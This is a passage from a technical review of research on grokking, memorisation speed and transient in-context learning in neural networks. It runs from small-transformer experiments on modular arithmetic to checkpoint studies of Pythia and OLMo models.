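In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye measured both times in one family of small transformers. They trained the networks on half of the p(p − 1) possible divisions modulo a prime p and tested them on the other half. Every network had two layers and one attention head, and only the width varied. The main experiments covered ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten random seeds for each combination of prime and width and at most 5,000 passes through the data. Training used strong weight decay and dropout, which switches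 off random parts of the network at each step.

Generalisation time was the number of passes a network needed to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen divisions. Memorisation is harder to time on the real task because a network can fit the training divisions by either memorising or generalising. Song and Ye therefore trained the same networks on random sequences with random labels, containing as many bits as the real training set, and recorded when training accuracy reached 99%.

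A network size counted as grokking consistently if all ten runs reached 99% accuracy on the training data before reaching 98% on the unseen data. The smallest such size is the onset of grokking. This definition is much looser than the usual one, since a delay of a single pass is enough. Near the onset, the shortest delay among the ten runs was often only one to five passes.

### From bits to training time

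For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 divisions. A random label is one of 115 symbols (the 113 numbers and two special tokens), so it carries log₂ 115, or 6.85 bits, and the whole set carries about 43,300 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, so a network with about 55,000 parameters could just memorise the set. Networks with more capacity than this still generalised without any delay, so capacity alone does not determine the size at which grokking begins.

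Capacity did predict how long memorising takes. Let the *capacity fraction* f be the number of bits to store divided by the number the network can hold:

f = 43,300 / (0.785 × P), where P is the number of parameters.

When Song and Ye plotted memorisation time against f, the results for different primes and widths fell roughly on one curve:

T_mem ≈ 12.07 e^(11.11f) passes.

Memorising takes about 41 passes with 500,000 parameters (f = 0.11) and about 3,200 with 110,000 (f = 0.50). A network 4.5 times smaller therefore memorises almost 80 times more slowly, even though it still has twice the capacity it needs.

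To compare memorising with generalising, they made a second fit that left out networks with f below 0.22. It has different constants:

T_mem ≈ 2.94 e^(15.5f) and T_gen ≈ 8.02 × 10^8 × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11).

For p = 113, the formulas give these times, in passes:

| Parameters | Capacity fraction | Memorising, first fit | Memorising, second fit | Generalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 0.50 | 3,200 | 7,000 | 240 |
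| 200,000 | 0.28 | 260 | 210 | 120 |
| 240,000 | 0.23 | 160 | 100 | 100 |
| 500,000 | 0.11 | 41 | 16 | 45 |

Memorising becomes the faster route at about 240,000 parameters under the second fit and at about 380,000 under the first.

Neither formula is reliable for the smallest or largest networks in the range. Both fits leave out runs that had not memorised their data after 5,000 passes, so they underestimate the time in small networks. Two longer runs with about 113,500 parameters took 10,416 and 11,724 passes, while the first fit gives 2,700 and the second 5,500. In large networks, the formula for generalising also seems to underestimate the time. One run with 554,000 parameters took 95 passes, while the formula gives 40.

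### Why a fuller network memorises more slowly

Song and Ye suggest that memorising slows down because the stored examples interfere with each other. Suppose that a network changes its weights to store one more example, and that protecting each example it already holds cancels a fraction c/P of the change. After n examples, the remaining fraction is

(1 − c/P)^n ≈ e^(−nc/P).

If the time to finish memorising is inversely proportional to this fraction, the time grows as e^(nc/P). The exponent depends on the number of examples per parameter, as it does in the measurements. Song and Ye set c to the number of labels minus one. For p = 113, this gives nc/P = 13.1f, which lies between the fitted values of 11.1f and 15.5f.

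The agreement is weaker than it looks, because they chose this value of c after seeing the fits and did not measure how strongly examples interfere in the transformer. The model also leaves out batch size, which has a large effect. In a separate analysis, the factor that multiplies f fell from 17.6 to 7.2 when every step used the whole training set, so noise from small batches seems to cause much of the slowdown.

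### Where grokking begins, and where it ends

The smallest networks could not learn the task within 5,000 passes through the data. Mid-sized networks generalised without a delay, because they learned the general method before they could have memorised the data. The largest networks memorised first and generalised later.

Across the ten primes, the model size at which the two measured times cross had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking begins. Anything that grows steadily with the prime would also have a high rank correlation, so the more informative result is that the crossing size predicted the onset better than either the prime alone or the size at which capacity matches the data.

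Grokking typically began at a model size about 32% below the predicted one. Song and Ye do not explain this gap, but real divisions may be easier to memorise than random sequences with the same number of bits. If so, the true memorisation time would be shorter than the measured one, and grokking would begin in smaller networks.

The formulas also predict that grokking disappears for large primes. In the second fit, memorisation takes at least 2.94 passes at any network size, while the generalisation time keeps falling as the network grows. The two curves therefore cross twice, and grokking should occur only between the crossings. For p = 113, this range runs from about 240,000 to 5 million parameters. A larger prime gives the network more to memorise, which narrows the range until it vanishes at p ≈ 168 (95% interval 149 to 193).

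Song and Ye tested this on primes up to 199. The range of sizes with consistent grokking did narrow, but they found five cases beyond the predicted limit, three at p = 173 and one each at 181 and 191. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs, though at 197 one size showed a delay of one or two passes in eight of the ten. Grokking seems to fade gradually, and the limit depends partly on the requirement that all ten runs agree.

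Reducing the training data gave clearer support. With half of all divisions in the training set, no model size grokked consistently at p = 197. With 40%, grokking began at about 760,000 parameters, and with 25%, at about 107,000. This shift is expected if less data makes memorising faster. But the second crossing remains unconfirmed. Very wide networks generalised more slowly than the formula predicts, and some still had average delays of more than 30 passes.

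### Limits of the size prediction

Ten primes are a small sample, and the generalisation time is not an independent forecast of the delay because both come from the same training runs. The generalisation time Song and Ye measured may also partly reflect memorisation, which could slow the general method they were trying to time.

The predicted crossing also depends on how training accuracy is scored. It was measured with dropout on, while accuracy on unseen data was measured with dropout off. Scoring the training data with dropout off made memorisation appear two to fourteen times faster, which would move the predicted crossing to smaller networks.

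The gap between prediction and onset also changed with the training settings. The onset was about 9% below the predicted size with 70% of the divisions as training data, and 78% below with weight decay of 0.01 instead of 1. The prediction therefore has to be calibrated separately for each setting. The tests of depth and initial weight size were inconclusive because Song and Ye could locate both the crossing and the onset in only 2 of 25 cases for depth and 5 of 15 for initial weight size.

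### Larger language models memorise faster

The link between size and memorisation speed also appears in much larger networks. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a token (a word or piece of a word) as memorised if the model ranked it most likely, given the text before it. On WikiText-103, a set of about 103 million tokens, larger models needed fewer passes through the training data to memorise 90% of it, even when all sizes used the same learning rate.

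Overfitting does not explain the difference, since larger models also memorised more of the training text before their performance on unseen text began to worsen. The one exception was in models that fill in hidden words, where smaller networks were quicker to memorise any share of the data up to about 60%, and larger ones were quicker to reach higher levels.

This measure mixes memorisation with general skill, because a model can often predict the next word from grammar or common knowledge. Random data remove that problem. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger transformers also needed fewer presentations to memorise random sequences of bits. Networks of all sizes memorised faster with practice, and sped up at about the same rate, but larger ones kept improving for longer. After the switch to new sequences, their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of them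 after a single presentation.

The capacity fraction cannot explain the whole effect, because practice speeds up memorisation even when network size and the amount of data stay the same. A network may memorise quickly both because it has spare capacity and because it has learned to store things well. Tirumala and colleagues did not settle on a cause.

### Grokking across model sizes

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, proposed that increasing a network's size has much the same effect as training it for longer. They describe a network as a set of patterns. The share of the training data that each pattern classifies grows along an S-shaped curve with its own speed, midpoint and ceiling. Grokking occurs when the network learns a fast pattern that generalises badly before a slow one that generalises well and is finally preferred.

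If making a network larger has a similar effect to training it longer, networks of increasing size that are trained equally long should show the same sequence as one network over time. Davies and colleagues trained transformers of different widths for 400,000 steps on division modulo 97. As width increased, training accuracy became nearly perfect first, and accuracy on unseen divisions rose only in wider networks. They call this *model-wise grokking*.

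The small networks of Davies and colleagues memorised without generalising, while those of Song and Ye generalised at once. A likely reason is that Davies and colleagues used much weaker weight decay, typically 0.00001, against 1 in the main experiments of Song and Ye. Very weak decay can make generalising so slow that even a small network memorises first. The effect of size on which solution comes first therefore depends on how fast each is to begin with.

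It is also unclear how much extra size speeds up the general solution. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks without attention on modular addition and division, using 384 combinations of settings. Doubling the width cut the generalisation time by a factor of only about 1.2, while doubling the training data cut it by a factor of about four. In Song and Ye's formula, however, doubling the width cuts it by a factor of more than four.

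The two results cover different networks and sizes. Kataria tested only three widths, with one seed for most combinations. Song and Ye fitted their formula to small networks, where extra width may help most. They also followed a single run at each of four larger widths, from 64 to 512, and found that doubling the width shortened the generalisation time by less than 10% on average. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which larger models did not necessarily grok faster.

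### When size changes which solution is preferred

Size may also affect which solution a network ends up using. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues to networks of different sizes. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, with 11 seeds for each setting. A network of width 32 needed about 4,000 examples to reach nearly perfect accuracy on unseen sums, while one of width 64 needed about 3,000. They conclude that larger networks have a lower critical dataset size, above which the general solution needs smaller weights than memorization.

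A larger network can also memorise more examples, so one limit falls with size while the other rises. Huang and colleagues use the two limits to predict how training will go:

| Training set | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Too large to memorise | Memorises part of the data, then learns the general method |
| Small enough to memorise, but below the critical size | Memorises and stays there |
| Small enough to memorise, and above the critical size | Memorises, then generalises |
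| Close to the critical size | Ends with a mixture of both |

In the first case, the network generalises because memorising leaves errors. Its weight norm rises as it generalises, whereas in ordinary grokking the norm falls. The second case has been called "ungrokking", although these networks never generalised.

The prediction implies that making a network larger can make it worse on unseen data. With 2,600 training examples, networks narrower than 24 learned some of the general method because they could not memorise everything. Networks of widths 24 to 40 could memorise everything and got almost no unseen sums right. Accuracy rose again in wider networks. This pattern, in which performance improves, gets worse and improves again as size increases, is called *double descent*. With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, accuracy improved steadily with width.

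The smaller networks might have stopped memorising with more training. If so, their critical dataset size would look larger than it is.

Huang and colleagues also trained networks on 3,000 sums together with 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions that had random labels. The networks then had to be about 1,570 times larger before they generalised on the sums. Huang and colleagues suggest that a network needs plenty of spare capacity before it can use some for the general method. Storage alone is unlikely to explain so large a factor, because the random labels carry at most about 41,000 bits and adding more of them made little difference. Alternatively, the random labels may keep the memorising circuit in use, so the network gains less by replacing it on the sums.

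### When a larger model switches sooner

If a network learns the general solution first but training finally prefers memorisation, the network can switch only if it is large enough to memorise. Above that size, larger networks usually switch sooner. *The two clocks and the innovation window* reports that a larger GPT-style model began to memorise sooner than a smaller one on the same amount of data. But extra width can also reduce competition between the solutions, which may be why in-context learning on Omniglot lasted longer in wider networks.

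If memorisation comes first, extra size can make the memorising period longer or shorter. In the second fit of Song and Ye, a 1% increase in size shortens memorising by about 15.5f% and generalising by about 1.11%. The delay between the two grows with size as long as

15.5f × T_mem > 1.11 × T_gen.

For p = 113, the formulas give no delay at 240,000 parameters, a maximum of about 33 passes near 370,000, and 14 passes at a million. At first, extra size mainly speeds up memorisation, so the network relies on it for longer. Once memorisation is very fast, speeding it up further saves little time, and the delay depends mostly on the generalisation time. If generalisation speeds up as little with size as it did in Kataria's networks, the delay will shrink slowly after its maximum.

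The effect is larger when a small network never switches at all. On Huang and colleagues' account, a training set of 3,500 sums is below the critical size for a network of width 32 but above it for one of width 64. The narrower network would then keep at least part of its memorised solution permanently, while the wider one would eventually replace its own.

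## Whether the account holds on other tasks

Nguyen and Reddy developed their theory on one classification task. It suggests that on other tasks, the solution that needs less training should appear first, and that adding items or tasks should favour the general solution, because memorising then takes longer. Their formulas predict more, but they depend on an exponent measured in one kind of network and on the assumption that two separate circuits add their logits.

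### Four algorithms for Markov chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on mixtures of between 4 and 2,048 Markov chains, each with 10 states, using sequences of 512 states. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* later traced four circuits on the same task.

They distinguish the same four strategies under other names. They call generalising from the context *inference* and memorising the training chains *retrieval*. Each can use single states (unigrams) or neighbouring pairs (bigrams).

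Two tests show which kind of solution a network uses. Shuffling the context destroys the information about pairs but keeps the frequencies of single states, so a network that relies on bigrams predicts much worse. To detect retrieval, Park and colleagues gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random ones.

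They also approximated each checkpoint's behaviour as a weighted average of the four algorithms' probabilities, choosing non-negative weights that sum to one and bring the average as close as possible to the network's probabilities. With 64 chains, the largest weight moved from unigram inference to bigram inference. After about 1,000 steps, bigram retrieval slowly began to replace bigram inference. Bigram retrieval fits the training chains best but does worse on new ones, so performance on new chains declined.

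Park and colleagues fitted the decomposition's weights on the training chains only, yet the weights also predicted how the network's performance on new chains would rise and fall. The decomposition therefore describes more than the data used to fit it. They also found some evidence inside the network, where they could reconstruct the training chains' probabilities from MLP neurons once retrieval had taken over, but not while bigram inference dominated.

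However, a good fit to the outputs does not show that the network contains four separate circuits. The averaging also differs from Nguyen and Reddy's model, which adds logits. If there are two labels and two predictors each give the same one a probability of 0.9, averaging gives it a probability of 0.9, but adding logits gives about 0.99.

Some design choices changed which algorithm appeared first. With learned position embeddings instead of rotary encoding, a network trained on 128 chains used unigram retrieval long before either bigram algorithm appeared. When each token also encoded the latest transition, the unigram retrieval phase disappeared, because the network no longer needed attention to find pairs. Both results fit an explanation based on learning speed, since these changes affect how easily the network learns to use pairs.

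Making the network four times wider raised the number of chains needed for bigram inference 16-fold, to 1,024. The wider network could presumably still carry out bigram inference, so Park and colleagues conclude that it learned the retrieval algorithms relatively faster.

### Stable tasks and reliable contexts

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, varied how long a task stays the same during training and how far the network can trust its context. They compared ICL and IWL to two forms of biological adaptation, in which an organism responds to its surroundings within its lifetime or a population changes its genes over generations. They used two tasks:

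| | Omniglot | Sinusoid regression |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | One of two labels for a character | The height of the curve A sin(x + φ) at a new x |
| Context | Two labelled images, one of the same character as the query | Ten points on the curve |
| Stability | The chance that a character keeps its label from one training step to the next | How strongly A and φ depend on their previous values |
| Reliability | The chance ρ that a label in the context is correct | The variance σ² of the noise added to the points |

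On both tasks, the number α measures stability. It is 0 when the labels or curves are independent from step to step and 1 when they never change.

To find out which strategy a network was using, Ku and colleagues gave it examples from a newly drawn task. The context then called for one answer and the current training task for another. They measured the network's error relative to each answer and calculated

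ICL preference = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL).

An error of 0.1 relative to the context's answer and 0.9 relative to the training task's answer gives a preference of 0.9. The transformers had four layers and a width of 128, and trained for 50,000 steps in batches of 128 sequences. Ku and colleagues used three random seeds for each setting.

Stable tasks favoured in-weight learning, while changing tasks with reliable contexts favoured in-context learning. On Omniglot with fixed labels, the networks first relied on the context and gradually shifted towards stored labels. On sinusoids with α = 0.8, they instead relied on their weights first and learned to use the context later, especially when the points had little noise.

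One exception was Omniglot with fixed labels and a perfectly reliable context, where the preference for ICL was still strong at the end of training. This does not show that ICL would have lasted, because in the earlier experiments on Omniglot it had not begun to fade even after 500,000 steps.

The sinusoid result also has a simpler explanation, which is that raising α makes the curves more alike as well as more stable. Each new amplitude and phase equals α times the old value plus (1 − α) times a random draw, so at α = 0.8 the amplitudes and phases vary only a third as much as at α = 0. The network can then make fairly good predictions by storing one average curve, which is much easier than learning to fit any curve from ten points.

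Ku and colleagues tested whether networks first use the strategy that accumulates less loss while it is being learned. To measure this for each strategy separately, they trained networks in settings that strongly favoured that strategy and added up the loss over the whole run. ICL had the lower total on Omniglot, and IWL had the lower total on sinusoids. In both cases, networks first used the strategy with the lower total.

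This total depends on final accuracy as well as learning speed, because a solution that learns quickly but never becomes accurate keeps adding to it. In the opening toy example with two loss curves, the fast solution would accumulate a loss of about 5,009 over 50,000 steps, while the slow one would accumulate 100. Ranking the solutions by this total would therefore wrongly predict that the slow one appears first.

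Changing the number of Omniglot characters gives better evidence, because it can reverse the order of the two solutions within a single task. Ku and colleagues reduced the number from 1,623 to 100, with α at 0.999 and ρ at 0.95. The networks preferred ICL throughout with all 1,623 characters, but with 100 they started with IWL and later switched to ICL. Fewer labels are quicker to memorise. If memorisation time grows as K^0.7, it falls by a factor of seven. Ku and colleagues' estimate of the number of sequences needed to see every character often enough falls by a factor of about 26.

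The later switch to ICL is harder to interpret. At α = 0.999, each label changes about once every 2,000 steps, so the network has to keep updating what it has stored. The learning rate also fell during training, which would have slowed those updates and may have helped ICL take over.

### Regression and urns

Transformers again learned the general solution first when the task was linear regression from examples in the context. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on up to 32,768 tasks. The tasks and sequences had the same form as those of Raventós and colleagues.

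With 16 to 128 training tasks, the networks approached ridge regression, the general method, and then moved towards the predictor that stores the training tasks. With 362 tasks or more, they stayed close to ridge regression until training ended. With 182 or 256, they finished between the two predictors.

Carroll and colleagues also followed the change with an analysis that did not require specifying the two solutions in advance. They recorded each checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 sequences and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these predictions varied. The second direction roughly matched the difference between ridge regression and memorising. As the number of tasks rose towards the threshold, the path training took to memorising bent further towards ridge regression. The first two directions covered only 27.5% of the variation, so they left out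 much of what changed during training.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* covers regression, classification and a simpler task called Balls & Urns. In this task, each urn has its own mixture of ball types. The network receives a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next ball. The general solution counts how often each type has appeared and adds one to every count. The memorising solution uses the counts to work out which of the training urns the balls came from.

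On the balls-and-urns task, a one-layer transformer showed transience without an induction head when the number of urns was intermediate. Because the order of the balls does not matter, a general solution needs only simple counts, yet it can still be transient.

### Accuracy against complexity

Both the regression study and the urn study offer an explanation in which learning speed plays no direct part. On this view, training trades accuracy against complexity in a way that depends on how much data the network has seen. Early on, the evidence for a complicated solution is too weak to justify its extra complexity, so the network uses a simpler, general one. Each further sequence adds evidence for memorising the training tasks, which is more complicated but fits them better, and the network switches once this evidence outweighs the extra complexity. The same trade-off explains why the switch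 comes later with more tasks, since adding tasks makes memorising more complicated and reduces its advantage in accuracy. The explanation also applies to networks whose circuits nobody has identified.

The workshop paper *Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning* reaches a similar conclusion for Markov chains. It argues that any general solution is transient if gradient descent can reach another solution that fits the training distribution better.

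Carroll and colleagues base their version on a result from Bayesian statistics. After n samples, a solution with loss ℓ and complexity λ has a score of approximately

nℓ + λ ln n,

and the solution with the lower score is preferred. The complexity λ is higher when small changes to the weights raise the loss more. Suppose that memorising has a loss lower by 0.01 and a complexity higher by 10. The preference then switches to memorising at about 9,100 samples. If memorising lowers the loss by only 0.001, the switch comes at about 117,000.

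Their measurements partly support this. As the number of tasks grew, the difference in loss shrank. The estimated complexity of the memorising networks rose, passing that of ridge regression at around the number of tasks where transience began. However, the estimate stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, possibly because the networks had not fully learned the memorising solution.

The formula also describes Bayesian inference, and Carroll and colleagues do not claim that gradient descent follows it exactly. It predicts that networks will always end up memorising if that gives a lower loss, but theirs kept using ridge regression above the threshold. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was limited capacity, too little training or something else. The two terms also do not explain grokking, in which the later solution is the simpler one.

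The version in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* makes quantitative predictions. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

Here ΔL is how much lower the loss is for memorising than for the other solution, and ΔK is the extra complexity of memorising, adjusted by an exponent β. The exponent α describes how inefficiently the network uses data and is unrelated to the α of Ku and colleagues. The model predicts the network's output as a weighted average of the two solutions, where memorising has weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)). To estimate complexity, the study compressed the computer code for each solution together with any stored tasks. It then fitted α, β and γ to the networks' predictions.

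The crossover comes when η is zero, at

N* = (ΔK / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the extra complexity quadruples the crossover time, and so does halving the advantage in loss. The formula predicts that the crossover time rises more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and the Balls & Urns networks showed this pattern. Reaching the crossover took runs of up to 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512, and both crossovers came later than the formula predicted.

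The model's predictions came close to the networks' outputs across 72 combinations of task and network settings, including some that the study had left out of the fit. In regression, the model explained 97% of the variation on average. But with a constant learning rate, many networks stopped partway between the two solutions, whereas the model predicts that they eventually memorise completely. Lowering the learning rate over time brought some runs closer to the prediction. This improvement was fragile, since one regression run followed the prediction after a warm-up of 500 steps but not after one of 5,000.

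The measure of complexity also failed in three classification settings, where the compressed code for copying was about as short as the code for memorising a few items, but the transformers strongly preferred to memorise. The study corrected for this by multiplying the size of the copying code by five. A solution that a short computer program can describe can therefore still be hard for a transformer to learn. Once researchers adjust the measure to match what a network learns easily, it partly reflects learning speed.

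### What carries over

The account's predictions about which strategy appears first hold up best on other tasks. On both of Ku and colleagues' tasks, the strategy that was easier to learn came first, and making memorisation easier reversed the order on Omniglot. The accuracy-complexity account can also explain these results, because 100 labels take less space to describe than 1,623, and one average curve is simpler than a method for fitting curves. The experiments therefore support the general pattern but don't show which account is right.

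The effect of task diversity also holds on other tasks. More tasks favoured the general solution on Markov chains, regression, classification and urns, and diffusion models trained on more images start to copy them later. But the number of tasks at which the behaviour changes differs between setups. Carroll and colleagues found a threshold of at most 362 regression tasks, at least 45 times lower than the one Raventós and colleagues found in a network with fewer weights. The Raventós network had eight layers instead of two, among other differences, so total capacity alone cannot predict the threshold.

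There is no reason to expect the exponents to hold on other tasks either. The time MLPs took to memorise labels grew as K^0.7, while the steeper growth on urns was in the time a transformer took to replace one working solution with another. The switch can go in either direction, depending on which solution is learned faster and which has the lower final loss.

The theory's least secure assumption is that the two solutions are separate circuits whose logits add together. Weighted averages of probabilities describe the networks' behaviour well on Markov chains and urns, and a regression network outputs a number rather than logits. None of these results requires the two solutions to occupy separate parts of the network.

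### A prediction that separates the two accounts

The two accounts differ on what happens if an experimenter slows the learning of one solution without changing its loss or complexity. In the classification task, this means dividing the learning rate by ten for the parts of the network that learn to copy. The network can still compute the same functions, and copying and memorising still fit the data as well as before.

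The learning-speed account predicts that copying will then need many more items to appear. In Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model, copying takes ten times as long to develop, which raises the threshold number of items by a factor of 10^(1/0.7), or about 27. If the number of items is between the old and new thresholds, the network should memorise first instead of copying. The accuracy-complexity account predicts no change in the threshold or the order, as long as α, β and γ keep the values fitted to the original network.

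The Markov-chain experiment that slowed the induction head comes close to this test. The threshold roughly doubled, which favours learning speed as the explanation of which solution appears first. However, the experiment slowed only one part of the circuit, so it does not test the factor of 27. It also did not include a comparison with a fitted accuracy-complexity model. Such a model could fit the change if researchers refitted its parameters after the intervention, so a fair test would have to fix them beforehand.

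## Evidence from the checkpoints of large language models

Most of the experiments so far used small networks and artificial tasks. To test whether large language models also switch between solutions, researchers need checkpoints from throughout training, which few developers publish. The main public series are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, according to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). Eleven come from the first 512 steps, and the rest come every 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens. The full run covers 300 billion tokens.

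Checkpoints can provide three kinds of evidence, which differ in strength. The weakest is evidence of *order*, where one behaviour appears before another, though both may last. Evidence of *displacement* is stronger because a later behaviour or circuit replaces the early one, but the model may lose no ability if the later circuit does the same job better. The strongest is evidence of *transience*, where the model loses an ability while its training loss is still falling.

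### From word frequencies to longer patterns

An *n-gram* is a sequence of n words. Unigram statistics are the frequencies of single words, and bigram statistics are the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring words. A model that had learned only bigram statistics would predict "York" after "New" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied 1,418 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, some of which were not transformers. At each checkpoint, they correlated the model's log-probabilities for about 78,000 words in context with the log-probabilities from n-gram counts in its training text. The correlation peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, and then for longer n-grams, up to five words, the longest they tested. As the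 correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

This is displacement, but it does not show that the models lost an ability, because a model that makes better use of the sentence should agree less with plain word frequency. The displacement was also incomplete, since the models still gave common words more probability than the five-word statistics justified.

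Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, found the same early reliance on n-grams in five training runs. They also tracked the loss on each of a million tokens of unseen text. The loss on a token sometimes rose or fell suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent across runs, so a model can get worse at particular predictions for reasons other than chance. The models were less likely to get worse at predicting frequent tokens, which they also learned earlier.

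Belrose, Pope and colleagues report the clearest case of an early ability getting worse in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). They generated artificial text with the same unigram or bigram frequencies as Pythia's training text but no longer-range structure, and measured each checkpoint's loss on it. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000 and then fell again. Loss on ordinary text normally falls fast at this stage, so the rise is a brief case of transience.

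Belrose and colleagues attribute the later recovery to in-context learning. After step 8,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's loss on bigram text began to fall over the course of a sequence, which suggests that the model was working out the artificial statistics from the context. In smaller models, the loss rose again late in training. The researchers speculate that all the models partly forget the statistics they learned early and that larger models have more room to keep them.

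The loss could also have risen because other circuits outweighed the bigram circuit, even if it still worked. Artificial text contains no long-range patterns, so circuits that detect them would add misleading logits. Michaelov and colleagues cite later work by Chang and Bergen that found bigram circuits in transformers throughout training, although they seemed less effective and less distinct towards the end. Either way, the models lost a crude approximation that is useful only on artificial text, a much smaller change than losing the ability to learn from context.

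### Induction heads and the heads that follow them

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning in large models, beyond literal copying. In the models it studied, these heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts. Before that, the models predicted from token frequencies and gained nothing from an earlier copy of the same sequence. In-context learning improved sharply as the heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture to make induction easier, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models developed it earlier. These results are good evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning, but they show only the order in which frequency-based prediction and copying appear.

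Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, followed what happens to these induction heads afterwards and compared them with *function-vector heads*, which carry a summary of the task. Suppose a prompt lists ten countries with their capitals and then names an eleventh. An induction head does not help, because the new country has no earlier copy in the prompt, whereas a function-vector head passes on something like "give the capital".

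They scored each head on both functions. The induction score is the share of attention that a head gives to the correct earlier token when a random sequence repeats. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

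In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads at about step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction.

This is displacement within individual heads, similar to the reuse of attention heads in the two-layer Omniglot network. However, accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt rose throughout training, so the models kept the ability to learn from context. They seem to have replaced a simple way of doing it with a better one.

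Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about the heads that change from induction heads to function-vector heads. The first is that induction is a stepping stone to the more effective function-vector mechanism, and the head stops performing induction once that mechanism develops. The second is that the head continues to perform induction alongside other functions, and its induction score falls only because its attention is more spread out. They consider the second harder to reconcile with their ablations, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

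The displacement also varies by task and architecture. In finished models with more than a billion parameters, removing pure induction heads hurt accuracy no more than removing random heads, but induction heads still mattered for predicting tokens late in a long text. Kapl and colleagues found that models that gain layers during training, or reuse the same layers, rely more on induction heads than ordinary models do, even for tasks with examples in the prompt.

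### Two ways to resume a sequence

The mechanism that seems easier can develop later than the one that seems harder. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small transformer on several sequences cut into pieces and mixed together. Each item in a sequence is a list of five numbers, and each sequence has its own rule for turning one item into the next. A label marks which sequence is about to resume. The network needs the label to predict the first item after it. From the second item on, it can ignore the label and recognise the sequence from the item it has just seen.

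The network first learned to predict the later items. It learned to use the label only after about 15 to 25 million training examples, depending on how many sequences were in the context. When Daniels and colleagues swapped in the label of another sequence, the trained network predicted the first item from the wrong sequence but then continued the right one. They also searched for the smallest circuit that could make each prediction. Of about 33,000 connections, the circuit for the first item used 200 and the circuit for the second used 40, with none in common.

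A further test showed displacement on one unusual kind of input: a label that had not yet appeared in the context, followed by the continuation of a familiar sequence. At first the network ignored the label and continued the sequence correctly. After about 30 million examples, its errors on the second and third items rose abruptly, as if it had begun to treat the familiar sequence as a new one, but it still predicted the later items well on normal inputs.

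Daniels and colleagues then looked for the same order in OLMo-2 7B. The prompt contained two examples of English-to-Spanish translation, marked only with "X:" and "Y:". Accuracy on the second token of the translation improved early and gradually, while accuracy on the first token jumped at about step 50,000, or roughly 210 billion tokens. The gap between the two accuracies disappeared when the labels were "English:" and "Spanish:". So before the jump, the model could already begin a translation, but it could not yet infer from the examples that it should. Both abilities lasted, so this is evidence only of the order in which the model learned them.

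*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes displacement inside the same model, using ten checkpoints from 5 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens. The model read facts about several people and then a question about one of them. Early in training, the person's name organised the model's internal representation of the question. Later, the order in which the text had mentioned the facts replaced the name in this role. This change began before the model's answers visibly improved. At 17 billion tokens, the order of mention already explained 29% of the variance in the representation, but the model chose the right answer among four only 24.9% of the time, which is about chance.

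### Copying the wrong name

A simple copying mechanism can make a language model perform worse than chance until another mechanism corrects it. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They counted an answer as correct if the model gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John".

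Accuracy started near 50%. In the 160-million-parameter model, it fell to 32% at step 2,000 and later rose close to 100%. The loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so the dip in accuracy was not visible in the overall loss. The same dip occurred in all nine further training runs, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights.

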